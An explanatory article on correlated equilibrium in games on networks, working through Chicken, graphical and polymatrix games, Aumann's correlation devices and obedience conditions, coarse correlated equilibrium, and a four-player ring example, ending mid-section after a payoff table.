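# Correlated equilibrium in games on networks: how shared signals correlate actions without communication

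## Games played on a network

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (Bacci, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a driver going home, whose travel time depends on the driver's own route and everyone else's. The standard notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A correlated equilibrium does not require independence, so players may act on statistically linked signals, such as the red and green lights that one traffic signal shows to crossing drivers.

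### Players, actions and payoffs

A game has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player under every action profile. An action profile is a list of one action for every player, and a payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for a player. A game with two players and two actions each has four action profiles, so a table with four cells describes the whole game.

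In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach the same crossing from different streets, and each can Yield or Go. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **First driver goes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) used these numbers in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, with the action Stop in place of Yield. Serna (2026) still teaches from the same table in *Some solution concepts for strategic games*.

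A best reply is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In Chicken, a driver's best reply is to go if the other yields, for 5 instead of 4, and to yield if the other goes, for 1 instead of 0. A profile is a Nash equilibrium when every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. Chicken has two Nash equilibria in fixed actions, each with one driver going and the other yielding. Both yielding gives the largest total, 8, but it is not an equilibrium because either driver could get 5 by going.

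Two other games serve as contrasts. In a pure coordination game, two players each pick A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. This game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### Mixed strategies and Nash's theorem

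No pair of fixed actions is stable in matching pennies, since the loser would rather have shown the other side. A stable pair exists if players can randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, which with two actions amounts to tossing a coin whose bias the player chooses. Payoffs are then averaged over the possible outcomes. Against a fair coin, a player in matching pennies averages 0 whatever they do, so if both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

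Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver yields with probability p, a driver's expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p from yielding and 5p from going. A driver will randomise only if these are equal, which happens at p = 1/2. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver therefore yields with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 2.5, less than the 4 each would get if both yielded. One time in four, both drivers go and get 0.

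Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave a second proof. It uses a rule that turns any list of mixed strategies, one per player, into another such list. For each player and each action, the rule takes the amount the player would gain by switching to that action outright, counting a loss as zero. It adds this gain to the action's probability, then rescales so that each player's probabilities again sum to one. The rule is continuous and the possible lists form a closed, solid region, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one list stays unchanged. No player can gain by deviating from that list. Every mixture includes some action whose payoff is no higher than the mixture's average. That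 action's gain is zero, so rescaling would shrink its probability unless all the player's other gains were zero as well.

Nash assumed that each participant acts "independently, without collaboration or communication with any of the ...". The probability of an action profile is therefore the product of the players' separate probabilities. If two drivers each toss a fair coin to decide whether to go, both go with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under Nash's assumption, they cannot keep these coin tosses and also rule out a crash.

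### Placing the game on a network

In a large population, a player often interacts with only a few others. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) gives the example of landowners along a road who each decide what to build. Each owner's payoff depends only on their own building and those to the north, to the south and across the road. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh 2013, first appeared in 2001) gives the examples of salespeople who compete with colleagues in adjoining regions, and of employees who deal with their immediate supervisors, who in turn deal with their own managers.

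A network consists of players and links between pairs of them, and two linked players are called neighbours. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions. With 100 players and two actions each, a full payoff table has one entry for every action profile, or 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) entries per player. If the players form a ring, each has two neighbours, so a player's payoff depends on only three actions. Each player then needs 2³ = 8 entries, and the whole game needs 800. In general, when every player has two actions, a player with d neighbours needs 2^(d+1) entries, so the table grows exponentially with the number of neighbours instead of the number of players.

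Any game can be put in this form by linking every player to every other, though this doesn't make its description any shorter. Kearns (2007), in *Graphical Games*, also warns that players can influence each other without being directly linked. If player 1 is linked to player 2, and player 2 to player 3, then players 1 and 3 influence each other through their effect on player 2's payoff. An equilibrium therefore has to be consistent across the whole network, even though each player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbors' actions.

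A polymatrix game is a graphical game with simpler payoffs. Each link has a two-player game, each player uses the same action in all of their games, and a player's total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from those games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, who cite work from 1968 and 1972 for the idea, define it with a two-player game between every pair of players. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) defines it on a graph with one game per link. The two definitions are equivalent if pairs without a link play a game whose payoffs are always zero.

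Each player uses the same action against every neighbour, so a driver in a polymatrix version of Chicken cannot go against one neighbour and yield to another. Adding up the payoffs from each link also shortens the game's description. A player with ten neighbours needs 4 numbers per link, or 40 in all, while a general graphical game needs 2,048. However, some payoffs cannot be written as a sum of two-player payoffs, such as one that gives a player 1 if two neighbours both go and 0 otherwise.

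An equilibrium can be hard to find even in a game with a short description. For games on a tree, a network without loops, Kearns and colleagues have a method that works inwards from the ends. Each player at an end sends their one neighbour a table of the pairs of mixed strategies, one for each of them, in which the end player's strategy is a best reply. The neighbour combines the tables they receive and sends a new one along, until the tables reach a player chosen as the root. The root picks a strategy that the tables allow, and the matching choices are passed back out to the ends. The method works because fixing one player's strategy splits the tree into pieces that no longer affect each other. If the strategies come from a fine grid of probabilities, it finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in the size of the game.

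Nash equilibria can be hard to find when the network has loops. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* reports a 2022 result that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium to within some fixed margin of error is PPAD-complete in polymatrix games, even when every player has two actions and at most three neighbours. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Zero-sum polymatrix games are an exception, and linear programming solves them quickly.

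### How actions can move together without influence

Two events are statistically independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Otherwise they are dependent, and learning that one happened changes the probability of the other. Two events can be dependent even if neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants.

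Suppose that the food is bad one night in ten, that bad food makes each actor ill with probability 0.8, and that on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or about 2.9%, of nights. The actual figure is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 7.3%. The meal is a common cause of both illnesses, and neither actor infects the other. The meal explains all of the dependence, because anyone who already knows whether the food was bad learns nothing more about one actor's health from hearing about the other's. Reichenbach held that every correlation between two events has such an explanation unless one event causes the other. Philosophers still dispute whether this is always true, and the hardest case is entangled particles in quantum mechanics.

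A traffic light correlates the actions of two drivers, as the meal did for the actors. Suppose the light shows green to one street and red to the other, each way round half the time, and both drivers follow it. Each driver goes half the time, just as if each had tossed their own fair coin, so the marginals (the distributions of each driver's own action taken alone) are the same. The light changes how the two actions combine, because one driver now goes exactly when the other stops.

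| Action profile | Payoffs | Independent coins | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 4, 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| First goes, second yields | 5, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| First yields, second goes | 1, 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both go | 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average payoff to each driver | | 2.5 | 3 |

The drivers don't communicate and need not see each other. Kearns describes the light as a single bit of shared information that allows a fair split of waiting times. At least with these payoffs, no one has to enforce it. A driver with a green light expects the other to yield, and gets 5 by going instead of 4 by yielding. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, and gets 1 by yielding instead of 0 by going. This makes the light a correlated equilibrium, although no pair of independent strategies could produce the right-hand column.

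### Four players in a ring

The smallest network on which these ideas become interesting is a ring of four players, numbered 1 to 4 in order around it, each of whom plays Chicken with both neighbours. It is a polymatrix game, so each player picks Yield or Go once and collects the sum of two payoffs. What a player earns depends only on how many of the two neighbours go:

| | No neighbour goes | One goes | Both go |
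|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from Yield** | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| **Payoff from Go** | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If all four players independently toss fair coins to choose between going and yielding, the probability that neither of a player's neighbours goes is 1/4, that one does is 1/2, and that both do is 1/4. Yielding then gives 8/4 + 5/2 + 2/4 = 5 on average, and going gives 10/4 + 5/2 + 0 = 5. Since the two averages are equal, tossing a fair coin is a best reply to neighbours who do the same, so this is a Nash equilibrium with an expected payoff of 5 for each player. That is twice the 2.5 from the same equilibrium in two-player Chicken, because each player has two neighbours.

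The natural baseline for the ring is five each, the expected payoff in the only Nash equilibrium where all four players behave alike. Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries, and the ring looks the same from every player's position. In this equilibrium, a collision, where both players on a link go, happens on one of the four links on average, and the chance of at least one collision in a given round is 9/16.

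The ring also has lopsided equilibria. If players 1 and 3 go while players 2 and 4 yield, no player gains by changing alone. The two who go earn 10 each and the two who yield earn 2 each, so the total rises from 20 to 24. But the same pattern with the pairs swapped is equally stable, and the game gives four players who choose independently no basis for deciding which pair should go.

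## What a correlated equilibrium is and how it differs from Nash equilibrium

Four players in a ring who choose independently cannot settle which pair should go. A traffic light solves the same problem for two drivers at a crossing. Aumann (1974) began the general theory of such signals in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, where he let players base their actions on random events unrelated to the game. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, noted that Aumann was mainly interested in events whose probabilities people disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Other researchers took up the simpler case in which everyone agrees on the probabilities, which Rosenthal named "correlated equilibrium" in 1974.

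### A random state that players observe differently

Aumann's construction adds to the game a chance event that picks one state from a list with fixed probabilities. Each player has a partition, which divides the list into groups, and learns only which group contains the chosen state. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each group in the player's partition. Players act at the same time, and their payoffs depend on the actions but not on the state. A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this enlarged game, so no player can gain by changing their rule while the others keep theirs.

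Suppose the state is High, Medium or Low, each with probability 1/3. The first driver learns only whether the state is High, and the second learns only whether it is Low. The first driver goes on High and otherwise yields, and the second goes on Low and otherwise yields. They never crash, and both yield on Medium, but a driver who yields doesn't know whether the other will go. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same device for a Chicken game with slightly different payoffs.

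### From observations to recommendations

A device can have thousands of states and intricate partitions, but a much simpler kind can produce every pattern of play that any device can. Given any correlated equilibrium in Aumann's sense, we can build a new device that draws the state as before but sends each player only a recommendation to take the action that player's rule would have prescribed. In the example above, the first driver receives Go on High and Yield on Medium or Low.

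Players still have no reason to disobey. Suppose a player's old rule prescribed Yield after two different observations. The rule was a best reply, so yielding was at least as good as going after each observation. A player who now receives only the word Yield cannot tell the two cases apart, but yielding is still at least as good on average because it is at least as good in both. Giving players less information removes some possible deviations and creates no new ones. The converse is immediate, because a device that draws an action profile and tells each player their own action is an example of Aumann's construction, with the action profiles as the states.

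This result, often called the canonical representation, lets one describe a correlated equilibrium by a single probability distribution over action profiles. It is the basis of the modern definition in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), which credits a conversation with Lloyd Shapley for making the equivalence clear. The equivalence holds for patterns of play but not for what the players know. Forges and Ray cite Bach and Perea (2020), who point out that players' beliefs when they choose, and the best actions given those beliefs, can differ between the original device and its simplified version.

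### The obedience conditions

Let p(a) be the probability that the device draws the action profile a. Write aᵢ for player i's part of the profile and a₋ᵢ for everyone else's. A player who receives aᵢ can work out how likely the others are to have received a₋ᵢ, which is p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) divided by the total probability of receiving aᵢ. The player should obey if, with these probabilities, aᵢ pays at least as much on average as every alternative bᵢ. Multiplying through by the total probability of receiving aᵢ removes the fraction, which leaves the obedience condition:

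Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over every combination of recommendations the other players might have received, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. There is one condition for each player, each recommendation and each alternative action, so a player with d actions has d(d − 1) conditions. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal, 2022) gives the same count. Every condition is a linear inequality in the probabilities, because the payoffs are fixed numbers and the probabilities are never multiplied together.

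Chicken has two players with two actions each, so there are four conditions. If the first driver receives Yield, obeying lowers the payoff by 1 when the other yields (4 instead of 5) and raises it by 1 when the other goes (1 instead of 0), so "first yields, second goes" must be at least as likely as "both yield". If the first driver receives Go, obeying raises the payoff by 1 when the other yields and lowers it by 1 when the other goes, so "first goes, second yields" must be at least as likely as "both go". The second driver's conditions mirror these. Together, the four conditions require each profile in which exactly one driver goes to be at least as likely as "both yield" and at least as likely as "both go".

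The three-state device passes this test. It puts 1/3 on each profile except "both go", which has probability 0. The same result follows from what a driver thinks after each recommendation:

| Recommendation | What the other driver received | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yield, for certain | 5 | 4 |
| Yield | Yield or Go, 1/2 each | (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 |

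A driver who receives Yield is indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Each driver's average payoff is (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3, or about 3.33, compared with 2.5 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 3 with the traffic light.

No correlated equilibrium of this game gives the drivers a larger expected total. The two payoffs add up to 8 if both yield, 6 if only one goes and 0 if both go. The expected total is therefore 6, plus twice the probability that both yield, minus six times the probability that both go. In a correlated equilibrium, the drivers cannot be more likely to both yield than to play either profile in which only one goes. The probability that both yield is therefore at most 1/3, and the expected total is at most 6⅔.

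A small change to the device removes this indifference. If the device puts 0.30 on "both yield" and 0.35 on each profile in which one driver goes, a driver who receives Yield expects about 2.38 from obeying and 2.31 from going. The average payoff falls only from 3.33 to 3.30. Bone and colleagues, who tested a similar device in the laboratory, chose payoffs that make all the obedience conditions strict.

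How well players do also depends on how they respond to what they observe. Suppose the three states stay the same, but the first driver now yields on High and otherwise goes, while the second yields on Low and otherwise goes. They now crash on Medium. A driver who goes thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so is again indifferent. A driver who yields knows the other is going, so yielding is best. This is also a correlated equilibrium, but each driver gets only 2 on average, less than from tossing independent coins.

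### Why the signal has to be private

A public signal, such as the traffic light, gives all the players the same information. Nothing else links their actions, so what they play after each value of the signal must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A public signal can therefore only randomize among Nash equilibria, and average payoffs are averages of Nash payoffs. In Chicken, the drivers' total payoff is 6 in either lopsided equilibrium and 5 in the mixed one, so with a public signal their total cannot average more than 6, and they cannot both average more than 3.

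To get more than that, both drivers must sometimes yield at once, and neither would yield if they knew the other was yielding too. If the three-state device announced both recommendations, each driver would see "both yield" on Medium and go, and they would crash. With private signals, a driver who receives Yield knows the other might go, and that risk is just large enough to make yielding worthwhile.

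The gap between correlated and Nash equilibrium payoffs can be wider. Forges and Ray reproduce an example from Aumann's 1974 article, a Chicken game in which each player has a third action. The extra action eliminates the two equilibria in which one player goes and the other yields, because a player who expects the other to go would rather take the third action than yield. The remaining Nash equilibria give each player 4, 14/3 or 56/23, so no public signal can give either player more than 14/3 (about 4.67), whereas the three-state device gives both players 5.

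Some signals work because some players see them and others do not. Aumann gives a three-player game in which players 1 and 2 each choose between two actions and player 3 has three. If player 3 chooses the middle action, all three players get 2 when players 1 and 2 coordinate and nothing when they do not. The other two actions are bets on which way players 1 and 2 coordinate, and a correct bet gives player 3 a payoff of 3. No Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. Now suppose players 1 and 2 see a fair coin toss that player 3 does not. Players 1 and 2 can coordinate on the result, and player 3 gets 2 from the middle action but only 1.5 on average from a bet, so all three get 2. If player 3 saw the coin too, a bet would give 3, so player 3 would no longer choose the middle action.

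A recommendation is thus both an instruction and evidence about what the others will do. Stein (2018), in *Error in Nash existence proof*, gives a game in which this evidence breaks an equilibrium. Two players each have two safe actions, which always pay 1, and a risky action, which pays 2 if the other player also takes it and 0 otherwise. If each player tosses a fair coin to choose between the first safe action and the risky one, they are in equilibrium. Suppose a device tosses the coins for them, but replaces the first safe action with the second whenever the other player's recommendation is the risky action. The equilibrium then breaks down, even though the two safe actions pay the same, because a player who receives the second safe action can infer that the other is about to take the risky one, and gets 2 instead of 1 by doing the same. This effect had undermined part of an earlier proof,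 by Stein and two colleagues, that Nash equilibria exist.

### The shape of the set

Nash equilibria are the correlated equilibria in which the players' actions are independent. In that case, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from their own recommendation. The obedience conditions then require only that every action a player uses is a best reply to the others' mixed strategies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

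Independence makes the set of Nash equilibria awkward to work with. An average of two Nash equilibria is usually not a Nash equilibrium: the traffic light is an even mixture of Chicken's two lopsided equilibria, and its actions are strongly dependent. An average of two correlated equilibria, however, is always a correlated equilibrium, because two distributions that satisfy a linear inequality still satisfy it when averaged. The correlated equilibria therefore form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. The polytope for Chicken has five corners:

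| Corner | Both yield | First goes | Second goes | Both go | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver always goes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5, 1 |
| Second driver always goes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 5 |
| Independent fair coins | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Private signals, no crashes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3.33, 3.33 |
| Private signals, never both yielding | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2, 2 |

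The three Nash equilibria are the corners of a triangle that contains everything public signals can achieve. The set of correlated equilibria has two more corners, one on each side of the triangle's plane, so it looks like two pyramids joined at the base.

*The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) computes the polytope for another game, in which two friends want to attend a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The polytope has the same shape, with five corners, three of which are Nash equilibria. But every pair of payoffs that a correlated equilibrium can produce in this game is also an average of Nash payoffs, so private signals add new patterns of play but no new payoffs. In Chicken, private signals can improve payoffs because the outcome with the highest total, both yielding, is not an equilibrium.

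Many games leave no room for correlation. The polytope of matching pennies, for example, is a single point, at which each player flips a fair coin. In *On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games*, Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal (2026) studied generic games, in which tiny changes to the payoffs do not alter the polytope's shape. A generic game with two players and two actions each has either a single correlated equilibrium or a polytope shaped like a double pyramid, as in Chicken. For generic games of any size, they proved that after deleting the actions that no correlated equilibrium uses, either one correlated equilibrium remains or the polytope has the full dimension that the number of action profiles allows. This settled, in a more general form, a conjecture by Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal about two-player games in which one player has two actions. Full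 dimension guarantees that some device satisfies every obedience condition with a margin, so small errors in the payoffs or probabilities do not give anyone a reason to disobey.

Linear inequalities are also easy to compute with. Finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff means maximising a linear function over the polytope, and standard linear programming methods do this in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Finding even one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, and Draisma and colleagues note that finding a second is NP-complete, so computer scientists believe no fast method can solve that problem in general. On a network, the advantage is less straightforward because the linear program has one variable for every action profile, so it grows exponentially with the number of players, however few neighbours they have.

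### Existence without a fixed point

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one. But the conditions that define a correlated equilibrium are linear, which suggests that a proof shouldn't need a fixed-point theorem. Hart and Schmeidler's *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* (1989) gave a proof that uses only linear duality.

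Their argument turns the question into a zero-sum game between two fictitious opponents, a proposer and a challenger. The proposer picks an action profile. The challenger picks a player and a switch from one action to another, such as "the first driver goes instead of yielding". If the profile has that player taking the action the switch starts from, the proposer pays the challenger what the player would gain by switching, or collects what the player would lose. Otherwise neither pays. A mixed strategy for the proposer is a distribution over action profiles, and it never loses on average, whatever the challenger does, exactly when it satisfies every obedience condition.

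The minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies that such a strategy exists if the proposer can avoid losing whenever the mixture of challenges is known in advance. To do this, the proposer treats the challenger's probabilities as rates at which each player moves from one action to another. The proposer then chooses action probabilities for each player that these movements leave unchanged, and has the players act independently. Each action therefore has a fixed average payoff against the other players, and as much probability flows into it as out of it. The gains and losses from switching cancel, so the proposer breaks even. Hart and Schmeidler also extended the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

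### Coarse correlated equilibrium

A player in a correlated equilibrium sees the recommendation and then decides whether to follow it. In 1978 Moulin and Vial considered players who must decide earlier. Each either commits to the device, accepting whatever action it selects, or opts out and picks one fixed action without seeing the recommendation. A distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by opting out while everyone else commits. Writing p₋ᵢ for the marginal distribution of the other players' actions, the condition for each player i and each fixed action bᵢ is:

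Σ p(a) × uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The left-hand sum runs over all action profiles, and the right-hand sum over the other players' actions. Summing a player's obedience conditions for a given bᵢ over all possible recommendations to that player gives this inequality, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two concepts coincide if every player has only two actions, as in Chicken, whether between two players or on a ring. A driver who opts out in favour of Go changes action only when the recommendation would have been Yield, so the driver gains by opting out exactly when disobeying Yield would be a gain.

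With three actions it can make a large one. Forges and Ray give an example from Moulin and Vial's paper, in which two players have the following payoffs:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives each player 3. Now let a device choose Top and Left, Middle and Centre, or Bottom and Right, with probability 1/3 each. Committing to follow the device gives each player 4 on average, while any fixed action gives at most 8/3, so neither player opts out and both do better than in the correlated equilibrium. The commitment is essential because a row player who was free to disobey would see Bottom, infer that the other player had Right, and choose Top for 4 instead of 2.

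### Correlated equilibrium as a consequence of rationality

Aumann's 1987 paper removes the device that players have so far had reason to obey. It starts from a puzzle about Nash equilibrium, which is stable once everyone expects it but gives players little reason to expect it in the first place. Each player should play their part only if the others will play theirs.

Aumann reinterprets the state as a complete description of the world, including each player's action. Each player has a prior, which is a probability distribution over the states held before receiving any information, and a partition, which groups the states the player cannot tell apart. Players know their own actions but are generally uncertain about other players' actions. A player is Bayes rational if their action maximises their expected payoff given what they know. Aumann proves that if all players have the same prior and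 are Bayes rational in every state, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium. As in the argument about recommendations, the chosen action does at least as well as any alternative in each group of states. Weighting each group by its probability under the shared prior and adding up gives the obedience conditions. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise in this way.

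In this account, the probability of 1/2 in matching pennies describes the opponent's uncertainty about which side a player will show. The player already knows and doesn't toss a coin. Correlation likewise doesn't require any arrangement between the players. Aumann imagines that players 1 and 2 went to the same business school and that player 3 doesn't know what the school teaches. Even if players 1 and 2 have never discussed the game, player 3 then expects them to act alike but doesn't know how they will act.

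The theorem depends on the common prior, which makes its conclusion restrictive. Aumann defends this assumption on the ground that probabilities, unlike tastes, should reflect information, so people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. It also lets economists study the effects of differences in information alone. Without it, the same proof gives only a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which each player's obedience conditions use that player's own probabilities. Aumann shows how little this rules out with a zero-sum game in which the only correlated equilibrium has the row player win 1. If the players' priors differ, both can instead settle on a part of the game where they play for stakes of 9. Each believes they have a 2/3 chance of winning, so each expects to win 3 from the other. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated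 Equilibria*, start from common knowledge of rationality alone and arrive at a refinement of subjective correlated equilibrium.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that the prior has no satisfactory interpretation. If the states only record what players believe, what they believe about each other's beliefs, and so on, then there was never an earlier time at which anyone held the prior, and assuming that the players shared it is meaningless. If there really was such a time, the players must have held beliefs about their own future actions. Gul finds this problematic and calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian.

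Aumann's 1987 paper had already answered part of this. Its states describe the situation as an outside observer would see it, and they include each player's own action because the other players do not know what that player has learned or will do. The player remains free to choose. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) addressed the missing earlier stage by characterising two local versions of the assumption for situations without one. This makes the assumption meaningful but gives no reason to think that real players satisfy it. Lipman (2003) showed how hard it would be to check. If one looks at players' beliefs about beliefs only up to some finite depth, a common prior implies little more than that the players agree on what is possible. Such evidence could seldom refute the assumption, and it could not support the strong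 conclusions that Aumann draws from it.

On Aumann's later view, nobody has to supply the device, because the differing information that people already have serves as one. Forges and Ray treat the mediator in the canonical version as a metaphor. By the theorem, rational players with a common prior will be in some correlated equilibrium, but it could be one in which drivers crash a third of the time or one in which they never do. Someone who designs a traffic light can choose the better one. Without a designer, something else has to select the equilibrium, and the economist Herbert Gintis gives that role to social norms, which he calls the "choreographer" of a correlated equilibrium. Players can also learn from experience instead of relying on a device. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* proves that when players keep adjusting their actions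 according to past regrets, their frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

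## Coordination and conflict on small networks

In a two-player game, a correlation device has to correlate only one pair of actions. On a network, recommendations that suit one link may conflict with those that suit another. This problem does not arise in coordination games, but in Chicken, whether it arises depends on the network.

### One coin for a whole network

Suppose every player picks A or B and earns 1 from each neighbour who picks the same. If all players see the same toss of a fair coin and play A on heads and B on tails, all neighbours match and every player earns the maximum, 1 per neighbour. Nobody wants to deviate, because a player who sees heads expects every neighbour to play A and would get 0 from B. This works on any network, and players don't need to know who is linked to whom.

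If the players toss their own coins instead, they match half of their neighbours on average, and this is also a Nash equilibrium. Fixed actions can be an equilibrium even when some neighbours mismatch. For example, suppose two triangles are joined by a single link, and everyone in one triangle plays A while everyone in the other plays B. Each player on the connecting link matches two of their three neighbours and would match only one after switching, so neither switches, although two players on their own would never settle on a mismatch. The public coin avoids the mismatch because all six players choose the same action.

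The players earn no more with the coin than they would with a firm custom of always playing A. The coin helps them settle which action to play, and this matters more when players disagree about which action is better.

### Battle of the sexes

Two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. Game theorists often call this game the battle of the sexes. Each friend gets 2 if they attend their own favourite concert together, 1 if they attend the other concert together, and 0 if they go separately.

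In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. If the Stravinsky lover goes to Bach with probability q, the Bach lover expects 2q from Bach and 1 − q from Stravinsky, and these are equal only when q = 1/3. The friends then meet with probability 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and each expects 2/3. Either friend would do better by always going to the other's favourite if the other knew this, since the payoff would then be 1.

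*Notes on Correlated Equilibrium* (Modica, 2024) analyzes a device that recommends the same concert to both friends, choosing each of the two concerts with probability 1/2. A friend who is told to attend Bach knows the other has been told the same, so following the recommendation gives a payoff of 2 or 1, depending on which concert that friend prefers, and ignoring it gives 0. Each friend's expected payoff is 3/2, because each is equally likely to get their preferred concert. No device could give them a larger total, because their payoffs add up to 3 whenever they meet, whichever concert they attend.

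With more players, equalising payoffs can lower the total. Suppose three friends, all linked to one another, include two Bach lovers and one Stravinsky lover, and each has the same payoffs on both links. If all three go to Bach, the Bach lovers get 4 each and the Stravinsky lover gets 2, for a total of 10. At Stravinsky the payoffs are 2, 2 and 4, for a total of 8. A fair coin gives everyone an expected payoff of 3, for a total of 9. Biasing the coin towards Bach raises the expected total but lowers the Stravinsky lover's expected payoff. Any bias gives a correlated equilibrium, since both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

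The timing of the signal also matters. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, add an earlier stage in which the Bach lover can take 5/4 and leave, or stay and play the concert game. Staying pays 3/2 on average under the coin, so a Bach lover who has not yet seen a recommendation stays. But if the device reveals all its recommendations at the start, a Bach lover who sees Stravinsky knows that staying pays only 1, and leaves. The Bach lover then stays only if both friends will go to Bach, because going to Stravinsky always pays less than 5/4.

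Anagnostides and colleagues get round this problem with a stricter concept, the constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which a player expects the same payoff from obeying any recommendation. In the concert game, one such equilibrium puts probability 1/3 each on both going to Bach, both going to Stravinsky, and each going to their own favourite. Each friend then expects a payoff of exactly 1 after either recommendation, so seeing it early doesn't change how well they expect the evening to go. However, their expected payoff falls from 3/2 to 1. These equilibria are also harder to find. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast approximate method for a fixed number of players, but prove that the problem is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games with many players.

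### Chicken on a ring of four

Chicken is an anti-coordination game, meaning that neighbours want to take different actions. Yann Bramoullé introduced such games on networks in 2007. With the payoffs used here, going earns a player 1 more than yielding for each neighbour who yields, and 1 less for each neighbour who goes. So a player wants to go if fewer than half of their neighbours go, and to yield if more than half do.

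Every profitable switch therefore increases the number of links whose two ends take different actions. If players switch one at a time, they reach a Nash equilibrium in fixed actions after at most as many switches as there are links. *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions* (2012) uses a function of this kind to show that such an equilibrium is always easy to find. It also describes the case where crashes are so bad that a player yields if even one neighbour goes. In that case, no two neighbours both go in equilibrium, and every player who yields has at least one neighbour who goes.

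On the ring of four, players 1 and 3 have the same two neighbours, players 2 and 4. If the expected number of goers among players 1 and 3 is below one, players 2 and 4 both go, and if it is above one, they both yield. The same holds with the pairs swapped. Every Nash equilibrium therefore has either one pair going and the other yielding, for a total payoff of 24, or exactly one expected goer in each pair, for a total of 20. A public signal can only randomise among these equilibria, so it cannot give the players more than 24 in total, or 6 each on average. A fair coin that decides which pair goes gives each player an expected payoff of 6.

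A private device can do better by sometimes having nobody go:

| What the device picks | Probability | Players 1 and 3 get | Players 2 and 4 get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 3 go | 1/3 | 10 | 2 |
| Players 2 and 4 go | 1/3 | 2 | 10 |
| Nobody goes | 1/3 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | | 20/3 | 20/3 |

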